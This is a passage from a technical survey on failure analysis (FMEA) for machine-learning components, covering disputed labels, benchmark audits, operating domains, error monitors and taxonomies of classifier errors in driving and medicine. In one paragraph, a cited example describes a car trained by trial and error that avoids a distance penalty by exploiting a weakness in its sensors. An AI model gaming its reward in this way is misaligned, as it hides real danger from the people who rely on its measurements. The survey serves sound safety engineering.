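Some models output a set of answers, and developers can adjust the size of these sets until they contain the right answer in a chosen share of cases. *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, by Stutz and colleagues (2023), tested this on skin conditions. Sets adjusted using majority labels should have covered 72 percent of the experts' opinions, but fell short by 10 percent on average. The opinions they missed were ones that the majority labels did not record.

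*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when annotators are very divided, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. If annotators split six to four on each of 100 images, a typical expert would match the majority on about 60, and a coin toss would match it on about 50, give or take 5. More images would make the two easier to tell apart, but the expert's score would still be low.

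### Faulty answers in current benchmarks

ImageNet is easy for current models, but harder tests have the same problem. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, had experts check every question and answer, with models as a second check. They approved 668 items unchanged, repaired 1,143, and marked the remaining 689, more than a quarter, as uncertain, sometimes because the experts could not settle a disagreement. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised test, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items where the original question or answer was wrong.

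In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists whether each apparent error in six physics tests came from the model, from a fault in the question or reference answer, or from the program that grades the answers. In one problem about the tension in a rope around three balls, the reference answer was √6P/18 and the model answered P/(3√6). These are equal, but the grading program gave the model no points. In the three tests from public exercises and exams, only 4 of the 152 cases the physicists examined were errors by the model.

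Other audits find fewer faults. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that 6.49 percent of the questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test, contain errors. It adds that translating a question can change its correct answer. *From Small to Large* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to check 612 medical exam questions and upheld the model's objections to 125 answers. Some of these answers were wrong, some had an equally good alternative, and others had become outdated. Without these questions, all twelve models scored two to three points higher, and their ranking hardly changed. A language model used as an auditor may share the blind spots of the models it helps grade, so clinicians still need to review the flagged questions.

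### Whether plural labels excuse every error

If several answers can be right, a developer may be able to defend almost any output. This is a danger when any answer an annotator gave counts as acceptable. Adding annotators can then only enlarge the set of acceptable answers, and one careless click on "motorcycle" would make "motorcycle" acceptable for the woman on the bicycle.

Reviewing only a model's apparent mistakes also biases the result in the model's favor. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that they never looked at photographs where a model's answer matched a wrong label, so their review could remove mistakes from the count but not add any.

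The same bias can greatly affect the physics results. In the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the experts examined only questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every attempt. The audited version kept 116 of the 202 questions, and the model's score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent. If the model had earned nothing on the 86 excluded questions, removing them would by itself have raised its score to about 82 percent. The physicists may have been right about all 86 exclusions, but they did not look for faults in the questions on which the model's answers had been marked correct. Claude Fable 5 was nearly level with GPT-5.6-Sol before the audit and 3 points behind it afterwards, which may be partly because the experts chose questions by GPT-5.6-Sol's failures.

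Another test in the same study is better evidence that faulty questions made models score below their real ability. In a set of 50 problems on the physics of solids and liquids, Ansari and colleagues repaired 29 and removed only one. With the same grading method, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0 to 87.2 percent, an increase that removing one question cannot explain.

A team can guard against excuses by fixing the adjudication rule before it tests the model. The rule should state who judges, how many judges must accept an answer, and what happens in a tie. It should also hide the model's output from the judges and include some cases where that output matched the label. *From Small to Large* comes close to this. Its auditor saw neither the models' answers nor their scores, and the 612 questions included 60 chosen at random from those that all twelve models had answered correctly. Zhai and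 colleagues had two independent teams propose each repair and allowed only changes that kept the question's purpose.

Judges can make mistakes even when the rule is set in advance. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that an expert correcting MMLU had accidentally replaced a right answer with a wrong one. But writing the rule down in advance at least prevents the team from choosing a more lenient one after seeing which answers its model got wrong.

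A team can also weigh errors by the harm they do. Even with more labels accepted as correct, 378 mistakes remained, and Vasudevan and colleagues graded about 41 percent of them "major". They called a mistake major if a person would find it obviously wrong, such as calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle, whereas severity in FMEA depends on the effect. Confusing dough with a jigsaw puzzle is harmless, but mistaking a melanoma for a hemangioma could lead to a patient's death, even if the mistake is understandable.

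A medical team could therefore require a model to mention any dangerous condition that at least one competent judge considers plausible. Model A would then fail on the disputed skin case because it left out melanoma, even though it listed the majority's answer. Under this rule, more healthy people would have tests they don't need. The team should also not read votes as probabilities, since four doctors out of ten choosing "melanoma" does not mean that 40 percent of such patients have it. Stutz and colleagues grouped the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk, but found that many cases still had no clear risk category.

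This suggests that the worksheet should have separate failure modes for "gives an answer that no competent judge would defend" and "leaves out a dangerous possibility that a judge named". A model can fail in the second way even when it agrees with most of the judges.

### Ground truth as a step in the process

Engineers also use FMEA to analyze how a product is made. Each row of a process FMEA covers a production step, such as tightening a bolt, and lists the ways that step can go wrong. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the development of trained models, which it divides into eleven steps, from requesting data to analyzing feedback on the finished model. None of the steps is about labeling, and the paper mentions noisy labels only in passing, as something that healthcare developers clean up while preparing the data.

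*The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) presents the next version, which adds a "Step 5" for constructing the ground truth or the reward signal (the score developers use to train a model by trial and error). It also adds a "Step Zero" for defining the problem and analyzing the hazards of the whole system.

The case for making labeling a separate step in the analysis is that testing a model against labels cannot reveal a mistake that the training and test labels share. If both sets of labels mark half-hidden deer as bushes, a model that does the same passes the test. The failure would deserve a detection rating near 10 unless somebody checks the labels themselves, and without a labeling step, nobody has a particular reason to do that.

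The 2025 template uses guide words such as "incorrect", "missing" and "too little" to prompt a team. For a road-user detector, the new step might produce rows like these:

| Guide word | How constructing the ground truth could fail | How the team could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | Labelers mark half-hidden deer as bushes | A second group relabels a random sample, including images the model got right |
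| Missing | The instructions do not cover people astride bicycles | Labelers disagree unusually often about one pair of categories |
| Too little | Only one person labels each image, so disagreement leaves no trace | Several people label the same sample independently |

The detector's worksheet lists a wrong label only as a cause, but the process worksheet lists it as a failure mode, and the team can then look for its causes, such as vague instructions.

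A reward signal needs the same analysis. If developers had used the program that rejected P/(3√6) to train a model, they would have penalized the model for right answers.

Teams that reuse existing labels also need this step. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) traces errors that developers copied unchanged from older datasets into newer benchmarks. The paper uses a statistical method from exam design to flag suspicious items without relabeling the whole set. Of the flagged items, 81 percent were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3 percent of the others. A team could use such a method to decide which labels to check first, but people would still have to determine whether a flagged item is mislabeled or has more than one right answer.

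## Inputs outside the intended operating domain

Suppose developers build a traffic-sign classifier for British roads, and a car that uses it travels to Germany. If the classifier misreads a German sign, people can agree about what the sign means and still disagree about whether the classifier has failed. They may define its operating domain differently, as the conditions the developers wrote down, the data they trained it on, or the inputs it gets right.

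### Three boundaries

The operating domain is the range of conditions and inputs for which the developers intend the model. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and roll by at most 10 degrees to either side, among other limits on its position and angle. The weather must be clear, and the image must show the whole runway in daylight. Anyone who knows the aircraft's position and angle can check most of these conditions without looking at the model.

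The training distribution is the population of inputs from which the training examples came, and nobody has written down where it ends. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, illustrate the problem by making small photographs progressively brighter. Their classifier is right on 93.7 percent of the original photographs, and on 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9 percent at the next three brightness levels. At some point the photographs no longer resemble the training data, but any cutoff would be arbitrary.

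Guérin and colleagues call the set of inputs that a model f gets right its model scope:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here Ω(x) is the correct answer for input x. The model scope is specific to one set of weights, so retraining can change it even if the operating domain and the data stay the same. Nobody can list it in full, because that would require the correct answer for every possible input.

These boundaries can differ a lot in practice. When Dario and colleagues compared their 12,212 training images with the written limits on the aircraft's position and angle, only 7,868 (64 percent) were within them. They removed the rest before training. Without this check, more than a third of the model's training images would have shown landings it was not intended for.

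Hawkins describes the inputs of his sign detector in two ways. The semantic input space covers the world the car drives in, such as its roads, weather and signs. The syntactic input space covers the data that reach the model, such as the size and resolution of the images. A sharp photograph of a German sign is syntactically fine but semantically outside a British domain. A photograph of a British stop sign taken by a camera with dead pixels is outside that domain only syntactically. Hawkins suggests rejecting images that are too dark or noisy, or that come from a damaged camera, but this check would not reject the photograph of the German sign.

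Kaindl and Kramer want a boundary within which engineers can rely on the model. They borrow the "applicability domain" from chemical risk assessment, where a model may interpolate between its training examples but not extrapolate beyond them. For example, chemists could use a model trained on alcohols with one to eight carbon atoms for a new alcohol with five, but not for one with twenty. Within the applicability domain, the rates of false alarms and misses must also stay below specified limits.

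Interpolation is much harder to define for images. Guérin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that even ordinary test images lie outside the region spanned by the training images, so a rule against extrapolation, taken literally, would forbid almost every use of an image classifier. The rule makes more sense when applied to a few quantities that engineers can measure, such as the distance to the runway or the amount of rain.

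### Right and wrong answers on both sides

An input can be inside or outside the operating domain, and the output can be right or wrong. Dario and colleagues' results on 2,212 test images show how often each combination occurred:

| | Right output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the landing limits | 63.9% | 15.6% |
| Outside the landing limits | 15.9% | 4.6% |

The model was wrong on about 20 percent of the images inside the written limits and 22 percent of those outside, so the limits were almost useless for predicting errors in this test. They could still be useful, because the images outside may have been only slightly outside, and the model might do much worse on a landing from 10 nautical miles away.

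Wrong outputs for inputs inside the operating domain are ordinary errors, which may cluster in weak regions of the domain. It is harder to classify correct outputs for inputs outside it. Dario and colleagues leave such cases out of their diagram of the input space, on the grounds that nobody should give the model these inputs. This is reasonable for a safety argument, since a team should not rely on performance it never promised or tested.

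A correct output is still correct when the input is outside the intended domain. A classifier intended for British roads will probably recognize a German stop sign, which looks much like a British one, and the car will stop where it should. Kaindl and Kramer compare operating conditions to temperature, which changes the probability that hardware fails. If a relay rated for 70 degrees opens correctly at 90, an engineer would not record a relay failure, but would want to know why the cabinet got so hot. Similarly, the classifier has not failed when it recognizes the German sign, though the component that should have detected that the car was abroad may have.

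### Four verdicts on an untaught sign

Germany marks priority roads with a yellow diamond, which Britain does not use. Hawkins trains his British detector on images from German roads and removes the signs that do not occur in the UK, so assume that the classifier's training data did not include the diamond. The classifier divides a probability of 1 among the sign types it was trained on, so its top answer is always one of them. Suppose a car using it in Germany passes a yellow diamond, and the classifier outputs "stop" with a probability of 0.97. The car brakes on a road where it has priority, and the car behind hits it.

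| Verdict | What it assumes | FMEA row |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | The classifier has no duties outside its written domain | None for the classifier |
| Failure to abstain | The classifier's function includes withholding an answer when it does not know the sign | Classifier: names a sign type for an untaught sign |
| Failure of the surrounding system | Another component could tell that the car had left Britain, and had the job of responding | Domain monitor: keeps using the classifier outside Britain |
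| Failure of the domain definition | The developers should have expected trips abroad | Process FMEA, problem definition: domain omits roads that customers use |

If Burton's contract assumes driving in Britain, the verdict is "no failure". This is fair to the classifier's developers, who never promised that it would read German signs. But if everyone involved takes this view, nobody's worksheet lists the crash. The verdict also applies less often than it may seem to, because Hawkins's second safety requirement forbids detecting a stop sign where there is none. He mentions trees and advertising boards as things the detector could confuse with one. If the detector reports "stop" on a British road for an object it was never taught to recognize, it therefore violates that requirement.

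The row for the surrounding system is probably the most useful one for the yellow diamond. A satellite receiver and a map can establish that the car is in Germany without interpreting an image. Dario and colleagues' monitor for the landing limits similarly uses the aircraft's position and angle. A location check would not help if Britain introduced a new sign after the developers had trained the classifier, because the car would still be in the right country. An analyst would then need the row about abstaining.

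Whether the domain definition failed depends on what the developers could have known. A carmaker that sells cars next to a ferry port can hardly be excused for leaving trips abroad out of the manual. The row belongs in the process FMEA, in the "Step Zero" that Schmitt and colleagues added for defining the problem. A similar question came up with the missing boar, but that animal was on a road where the developers had intended the car to drive.

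An investigator can enter all of the last three rows for the same crash, because different people would have to fix each problem. "No failure" is also compatible with these rows if it refers only to the classifier's ability to read British signs, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that nothing had failed.

### Whether unfamiliar inputs are the ones a model gets wrong

To make a classifier abstain, developers need a way to tell when not to trust its answer. Many researchers have worked on out-of-distribution detection, which scores each input's unfamiliarity and rejects inputs that score above a threshold. Error detection aims to reject wrong answers. The two can reject different inputs, because a model can classify an unfamiliar input correctly or a familiar one incorrectly.

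Guérin and colleagues tested how far this is true. They paired each of three image collections with nine kinds of unfamiliar images: three with classes the networks had not been trained on, three with changes such as blur, and three altered by an attacker. Two types of network classified all the images. Because the researchers knew where every image came from, they could simulate a perfect out-of-distribution detector and count how many of the networks' errors it caught.

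Even when the unfamiliar images came from classes the networks had not been taught, the perfect detector missed more than 7 percent of the errors in most cases, because the networks also made mistakes on familiar images. With the other kinds of unfamiliar images, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct answers. Networks can make mistakes even on their training data, and one misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images.

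The share of errors that an out-of-distribution detector misses depends heavily on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5 percent of familiar images and on all unfamiliar ones, which come from classes it wasn't trained on. With 1,000 images of each kind, it makes 50 + 1,000 = 1,050 errors. A perfect detector flags only the unfamiliar images, so it misses 50 of these errors, or about 5 percent. With 1,000 familiar images and only 10 unfamiliar ones, the classifier makes 60 errors and the detector misses the same 50, or 83 percent. A car that rarely encounters unfamiliar signs is closer to the second case.

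Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch, and *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues make a similar case in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), which compares methods from four research fields that had rarely been tested against each other. They test the methods on familiar images, images with 15 kinds of corruption, new subtypes of classes the model had learned, and entirely new classes. The images come from standard collections, tissue samples and wildlife cameras.

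The metric is the error rate among the answers that a method accepts, averaged over all possible thresholds. Suppose a method ranks four answers from most to least trustworthy, and only the third is wrong. If it accepts the top one, two, three or four answers, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average about 0.15. If it had ranked the wrong answer last, the average would be about 0.06.

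None of the published methods beat a very simple baseline across the full range of tests. The baseline uses the highest probability the classifier gives to any class. The table below compares it with a method that measures how far an image's internal representation is from those of the training images, for one network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. Lower numbers are better.

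| Test images | Highest probability | Distance from training images |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| Untaught subtypes of taught classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The distance method did better in two of the three tests with new classes but worse in every test where the network could have been right. For the tests with new classes, Jaeger and colleagues removed the network's errors on familiar images, so those results measure only how well each method separates new classes from correct answers.

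They also found that rounding can make the baseline look worse than it is. A confident network produces many probabilities so close to 1 that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to exactly 1, and the method can no longer rank them. In one test, the chance that a right answer ranked above a wrong one was 94.9 percent with 64-bit arithmetic and 85.9 percent with 32-bit.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

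Newer studies mostly confirm that detecting a classifier's errors on familiar inputs and detecting unfamiliar inputs are different tasks. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) finds that simple scores based on a classifier's probabilities are best at detecting errors on familiar images. It also finds that the best method for detecting unfamiliar images depends on the type of network and on how unfamiliar the images are.

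*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compares 19 existing methods of scoring a network's answers on altered or unusual images of classes it was trained on. On one network, using the highest class probability as the score ranked a right answer above a wrong one 85 percent of the time. Two methods from out-of-distribution research did so 71 and 49 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

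Shin and Kim also revise the earlier account, finding that unfamiliarity can help detect errors if the comparison is narrow enough. Their method checks whether an image is unusual for the class the model has chosen, using features that the probability does not already reflect. Combining this check with the model's highest class probability did at least as well as the probability alone in 382 of 385 tests. The gains were small. On the network where the baseline was weakest, the score rose from 83.2 to 84.1 percent. The method cannot detect an error when the image looks like a typical member of the wrong class. All the images in these comparisons showed taught classes, so the results provide little evidence about the yellow diamond.

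Dario and colleagues' runway test includes both kinds of monitor. One rejected images with unusual brightness, saturation, detail or edges. It rejected 19.1 percent of the ordinary test images, and the model was wrong on 21 percent of those. Since the model was wrong on 20 percent of all the images, rejecting images at random would have worked almost as well. Another monitor, which looked for unusual values inside the model, rejected 10.6 percent of the images, and the model was wrong on 38 percent of those.

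With heavy noise added to the images, the model was wrong on 82 percent of them. The monitor for unusual images rejected all of them, while the one that checked the model's internals caught fewer than 6 percent of the errors. This is a good reason to use both, though when Dario and colleagues combined them with the check on the landing limits, the three monitors caught only 48 percent of the errors on ordinary test images and rejected 39 percent of the correct answers.

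Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, also recommend two separate scores, one for whether the input is familiar and one for whether the answer is right. A system accepts an answer only if both scores are above their thresholds. Using two scores instead of one helped considerably when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, but only slightly when they were similar. Their evaluation counts every accepted unfamiliar input as a failure. This suits inputs from classes the model was never taught, because it has no right answer to give, but it would also count a right answer on the German stop sign as a failure.

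### Abstention as a required function

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain why a classifier may be confident about something it was never taught. A model trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane a cat if the airplane has features the model associates with cats. A model can also be uncertain about familiar images, for instance when they show several objects and have more than one right label. Uncertainty about which label to choose therefore doesn't reliably show whether any of the labels fits.

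In tests of 14 models, with thresholds that let through 95 percent of familiar images, methods based on the models' probabilities or similar scores also let through more than 60 percent of unfamiliar images on average. If a sign classifier did equally badly and met 10,000 signs of types it was trained on and 10 of other types, it would withhold 500 answers about the familiar types and still name a type for at least six of the unfamiliar signs. Some of the 500 withheld answers would have been wrong, so not all of them would be a loss.

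Developers can instead add a class for "anything else", but they have to choose the examples for it. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a model to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of other things. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but had trouble rejecting hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. A classifier trained with German signs as "anything else" might therefore reject Austrian signs but accept a new British one.

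If the worksheet lists abstention as a function, the requirement must set a minimum share of untaught signs for which the classifier withholds an answer and a maximum share of taught signs for which it does so. With only the minimum, a classifier that never answered would fully meet the requirement. The corresponding failure modes are "names a type for an untaught sign" and "withholds an answer for a clearly visible taught sign". The car also needs a safe response to "unknown", such as slowing down or asking the driver to take over, because ignoring an unknown sign could be as dangerous as misreading it.

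### Narrowing the domain after an accident

One objection to written domains is that a carmaker can rewrite them. If a car misses a stop sign in snow, the carmaker can exclude snow from the next version of the document, and under the contract such a miss no longer counts as a failure. In the extreme case, the carmaker could define the operating domain as the model scope, which contains only inputs that the detector gets right, so no error would ever count as a failure.

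Rewording the domain to exclude snow should not affect how investigators judge the earlier accident. If the carmaker keeps dated versions, they can use the domain in force on that day. For later accidents, the exclusion means that another part of the system has to keep the car from driving itself when snow falls. In the worksheet, "car keeps driving itself after snow begins" replaces "misses a stop sign in snow", with the same severity because the car still drives through the junction.

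Developers also narrow domains for good reasons. Hawkins expects them to revise the input space as tests reveal weaknesses. Under ISO/PAS 8800, if a component meets its requirements in only part of its input space, its developers must report this to the team responsible for the surrounding system, who can then take countermeasures.

Excluding a condition is useful only if the car can recognize that condition in time without knowing the right answer. A thermometer and a camera can give some warning of snow. No sensor can recognize "images that the detector gets wrong", and methods for detecting such images miss many of them. Exclusions also make the product less useful. In the runway test, the landing limits excluded 20.5 percent of the images, and the model was right on more than three-quarters of the excluded images.

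The objection is justified when a carmaker changes the document but not the car. If the cars drive themselves in snow as often as before, they will miss just as many stop signs, but the worksheet will no longer show those misses.

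## Failure modes defined by the kind of output error

Once a team has chosen a reference and an operating domain, it can tell which outputs are wrong, but it still has to divide them into failure modes. One way is to group them by what is wrong with them. An output may be missing or late, name the wrong class, or give a distance that is too long. The analyst can do this without knowing what was in the image or what happened inside the network.

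### A single kind of failure

The coarsest classification has only one failure mode, an incorrect output. It is based on the 2017 argument by Salay and colleagues that a fault in a network or its training set can only raise the error rate. They add that most failures of ordinary software are also incorrect outputs, and conclude that ISO 26262's existing recommendations on failure analysis apply to learned components too.

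Salay and colleagues say that engineers can also trace stranger hazardous behavior to a fault. Suppose developers train a car by trial and error and penalize it for driving too close to others. The car may learn to avoid the penalty by exploiting a weakness in its sensors so that they no longer register the distance. They place the fault in this case in the reward.

Defining failure modes by the kind of output error keeps them separate from their causes, so a bad training set is recorded as a cause and the wrong output as the failure mode. It also lets a team keep using tests that require only inputs and outputs. Salay and colleagues found that most of the techniques that applied to learned components without modification were of this kind, such as testing values at the edge of the permitted range.

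Besides hiding differences in severity, the single row has no obvious place for a correct answer that arrives too late.

A fault can make errors worse without making them more frequent, so the claim that a fault can only raise the error rate is also too strong. Suppose a network harmlessly confuses two warning signs 20 times in a test. After retraining, it no longer does so but reads a speed limit of 60 as 120 on 20 other images. The car is now more dangerous, although the error rate is the same. The comparison with ordinary software is a good reason to keep using FMEA, but engineers divide the incorrect outputs of ordinary software into several kinds too.

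### Errors at the interface

ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) offers such a division for spacecraft. Through ECSS, the European Space Agency, national space agencies and industry associations develop common standards. The handbook treats the model as the lowest unit of software, so the analyst does not break it down into layers or neurons. The rows depend on what the model should do and what passes in and out of it, so a team can write them before anyone decides how to build the model.

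The left column below paraphrases the ECSS failure modes, and the right column applies them to a network that reads speed-limit signs.

| ECSS failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Function not performed | The network gives no output for a clearly visible sign |
| Function performed wrongly | It outputs 80 for a 60 sign |
| Function performed at the wrong time | It outputs 60 two seconds after the car has passed the sign |
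| Too much or too little data | It receives 20 frames a second instead of 30 |
| Incorrect value | The previous processing step passes on a distorted image |
| Value out of range | The network gives the distance to the sign as −5 meters |
| Wrong data type | It sends a 32-bit number to a program that expects 16 bits |

For each row, the team works out the effect on the module and on the whole system. If the effect is catastrophic or critical, the two highest of four severity levels, the team should consider a safeguard.

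A simple program can detect several of these failures without knowing the right answer, by counting frames, checking the data type and rejecting negative distances. But if the network outputs 80 for a 60 sign, the output passes all these checks, because 80 is a single value of the right type and a real speed limit. Nearly all the errors that make learned models hard to analyze fall under "function performed wrongly", so the team still has little more than one row for them.

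### Failure types for categories

Campean and colleagues start from the seven types of function failure in the car industry's handbook and ask what kind of variable the output is. A distance is continuous, so an estimate can be slightly or far too long. They treat a speed limit as categorical, because the network has to choose it from a fixed list. For categorical outputs they drop two types, "degraded function" and "exceeding function", because information that has degraded or gone above a limit is a wrong value. They record every wrong value as "partial function".

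They also add an eighth type, "early function". Without it, a team would have to record a correct category that comes too soon as an unintended function. A continuous value that comes too soon could be either an unintended or an intermittent function, so two teams might classify the same event differently. With the new type, a categorical output has these possibilities:

| | On time | Early | Late |
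|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value | No failure | Unintended or early function | No function or intermittent function |
| Wrong value | Partial function | Unintended or early function | Unintended function |
| No value | No function | No function | No function |

A correct value that arrives late counts as an "intermittent function" failure if the rest of the system can compensate for the delay, and as a "no function" failure if it cannot.

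The sign reader outputs the limit and the distance to where it begins. Campean and colleagues analyze the two outputs separately because the network may report the right limit but overestimate the distance. That error is an "exceeding function", a failure type that doesn't apply to the limit. They add that if the two outputs tend to fail together, as they might when a sign is blurred, a team must account for the correlation.

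Speed limits have an order, so treating them as mere categories loses the direction of an error. Campean and colleagues mention two common complaints from drivers whose cars adjust their speed to the signs. Some cars brake harshly after detecting a limit that is too low, and others miss a sign and exceed the legal limit. If the limit is 60, an output of 30 leads to harsh braking, and an output of 120 leads to speeding. Both outputs count as "partial function" because they are wrong values, and the type that would have recorded the second as too high is one of the two that no longer apply. A team could keep the direction by splitting the row into "reports a limit that is too high" and "reports a limit that is too low".

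### Which class the model confuses with which

Most classes have no such order, but a team can still group wrong answers by the true class and the class the model predicted. Salay, Angus and Czarnecki proposed a classification FMEA in 2019 to analyze the risk from misclassification in automated driving. The literature review in *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lou, Deng and colleagues, 2022) includes it under safety analysis.

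The most direct row for a classifier is an ordered pair: the sign belongs to class A and the model answers B. For each of K classes, the model can give K − 1 wrong answers, so the number of pairs is

K × (K − 1)

Three classes give 6 pairs, and the 43 German sign types in Hawkins's example give 43 × 42 = 1,806. The 419 skin conditions the dermatologists chose from would give 175,142. If the sign reader can also miss a sign or report one that does not exist, "no sign" is a 44th class, which raises the number of pairs to 1,892.

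Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, avoid a worksheet of this length. Their worksheet has eight rows, and the first covers every case in which the system classifies a sign of one category as another. They then rate the severity of each pair in a separate table. Level 0 means no safety risk, level 1 means minor effects, and level 2 means that a serious accident is possible. These are their ratings for five German signs:

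| True sign | Answer: limit 60 | Answer: limit 120 | Answer: stop | Answer: danger | Answer: go right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit 60 | Correct | Serious | Serious | Minor | Minor |
| Limit 120 | Serious | Correct | Serious | Minor | Minor |
| Stop | Serious | Serious | Correct | No risk | No risk |
| Danger | Minor | Minor | No risk | Correct | No risk |
| Go right | No risk | No risk | No risk | No risk | Correct |

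The severity of confusing two signs depends on which one is actually present. Reading a 60 sign as "go right" has minor effects by their rating, but reading a "go right" sign as 60 carries no safety risk.

Some of the ratings are hard to defend. For example, Gao and colleagues assign no safety risk to misreading a stop sign as a general danger sign, though the car may then drive through a junction where it should have stopped. A table of pairs at least makes such judgments visible, so others can object to them.

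Several of their other seven rows are not failure modes of the classifier. A cyberattack is a cause, and so is an image that an attacker has altered to deceive the model, because the resulting failure is again a wrong class. The row "absence of input" is a failure of the camera or its connection. Campean and colleagues say that if the input is wrong, the analyst should record a failure of the function that supplied it.

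### Fewer errors or less harmful ones

Gao and colleagues use each confusion's share of all test images to estimate how often it occurs. They multiply this share by the score for the confusion's severity level (0, 1 or 10), then add up the results for all pairs. They leave out the detection rating because the system works in real time.

Their experiments combine three networks by weighted voting and test two sets of weights, one calculated from the networks' risk scores and one proposed by the language model GPT-4o. Each combination classified 6,315 images. The number of wrong answers below is calculated from the reported accuracy, and the last column gives 10 points for each serious error and 1 for each minor one.

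| Source of the voting weights | Wrong answers | Serious | Minor | Harmless | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 13 | 42 | 40 | 172 |
| Risk scores | 101 | 11 | 24 | 66 | 134 |

The combination based on risk scores makes more errors but has the lower risk. A difference of two serious errors could easily be chance, but a test with altered images gives stronger evidence. The researchers made small changes to each image to mislead the networks. VGG16 was then wrong on 43.2 percent of the images and EfficientNetB0 on 44.5 percent. A team that compared error rates alone would have chosen VGG16, even though it made 195 serious errors and EfficientNetB0 made only 118.

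The choice to score a serious error as 10 points can change which system looks safer. On unaltered images, EfficientNetB0 alone made 17 serious and 27 minor errors, while an equally weighted vote of all three networks made 14 serious and 47 minor ones. With 10 points for a serious error and 1 for a minor one, the vote looks safer, with 187 points to EfficientNetB0's 197, but lowering the score for a serious error to 5 makes EfficientNetB0 look safer, with 112 points to the vote's 117.

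Most pairs also have no observed errors on which to base an occurrence rating. A system that makes 95 errors can have confused at most 95 of the 1,806 pairs, so at least 1,711 pairs have a count of zero. The full test set has 12,630 images, an average of about 294 per sign type. A model that never reads a 60 sign as 120 in 294 independent trials may still have as much as a 1 percent chance of doing so. A team can rate the severity of a confusion it has never observed, but a count of zero does not justify an occurrence rating of "never".

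### Missed, invented and misplaced objects

A detector needs further rows because it also has to find and locate objects. Developers often report its false positive rate, which is how often it detects something that is not there. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) cites researchers who consider this rate uninformative about safety, because some false detections matter a great deal and others do not. They want engineers to list the possible faults of perception software, as engineers already do for hardware. Such a list would separate a false pedestrian from a false bicycle and turn continuous errors into yes-or-no faults, such as "places the stop sign more than 1.2 meters from its true position." According to the review, making these lists match the safety requirements is not easy.

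The kind of error can depend on how the tester matches detections to real objects. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian 2.5 meters from where he is actually standing. If the tester accepts matches up to 3 meters, the output counts as a detection with a position error. If the limit is 2 meters, a value the review mentions, the same output counts as two errors, a missed pedestrian and a false detection. A team therefore has to write down the matching rule before counting how often each failure mode occurs.

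The same kind of error can also have different effects. In their 2021 safety case, Salay and colleagues note that missing a vehicle may be hazardous when it is close but harmless when it is far away. *Between environmental perception and decision-making*, a thesis from TU Dortmund, makes the more general point that engineers have to consider both the rest of the processing and the vehicle's situation to find out whether a wrong class or a missing object leads to hazardous behavior.

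One measure in the review, PKL, scores a detector's errors by how much they affect the planner, the software that chooses the car's path. The entries in a public object detection contest would have ranked quite differently under PKL than under mean average precision, the usual score and the one Hawkins uses. The detector with the highest mean average precision may therefore not be the one whose errors affect the driving least.

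### Outputs that are acceptable but hazardous

The size of an error may not determine whether it is dangerous, so a team can judge the two separately. In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) compare each output with an accuracy bound, a requirement and a safety threshold. An output is accurate if its error is within the accuracy bound, inaccurate but operationally acceptable if the error is larger but still meets the requirement, and failed if it does not meet the requirement. Engineers derive the safety threshold from the state of the whole system, and an output beyond that threshold can put the system into a hazardous state.

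Suppose a network measures how far a car is from the line at the left edge of its lane. The accuracy bound is 0.10 meters, the requirement allows an error of 0.30 meters, and the safety threshold is 0.20 meters.

| Error | Within the accuracy bound? | Meets the requirement? | Within the safety threshold? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accurate and safe |
| 0.15 m | No | Yes | Yes | Inaccurate but acceptable, safe |
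| 0.25 m | No | Yes | No | Inaccurate but acceptable, hazardous |
| 0.35 m | No | No | No | Failed and hazardous |

An analyst who lists only departures from the requirement would miss the error of 0.25 meters, which meets the requirement but still endangers the car. The requirement is too loose, and the team should tighten it to 0.20 meters or less. If the safety threshold had been 0.40 meters, the error of 0.35 meters would have been a failure but not a hazard.

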